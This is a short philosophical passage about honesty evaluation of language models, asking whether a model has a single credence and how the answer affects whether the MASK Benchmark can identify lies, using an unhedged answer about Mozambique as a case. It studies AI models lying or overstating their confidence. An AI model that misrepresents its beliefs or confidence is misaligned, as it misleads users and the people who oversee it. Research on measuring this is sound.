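People who check models for honesty have to ask whether a model has a single credence. *The MASK Benchmark* uses questions about a model's beliefs to identify lies. If the model has a single credence of 0.6, its unhedged answer about Mozambique overstated its confidence. If it has several credences, the answer may have matched the one the model used to produce it. If its credence is a range that includes both 0.6 and values near 1, there may be no definite answer to whether it overstated its confidence. And if the model has no credence,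 its answer and its number don't match, but it hasn't misrepresented a belief.
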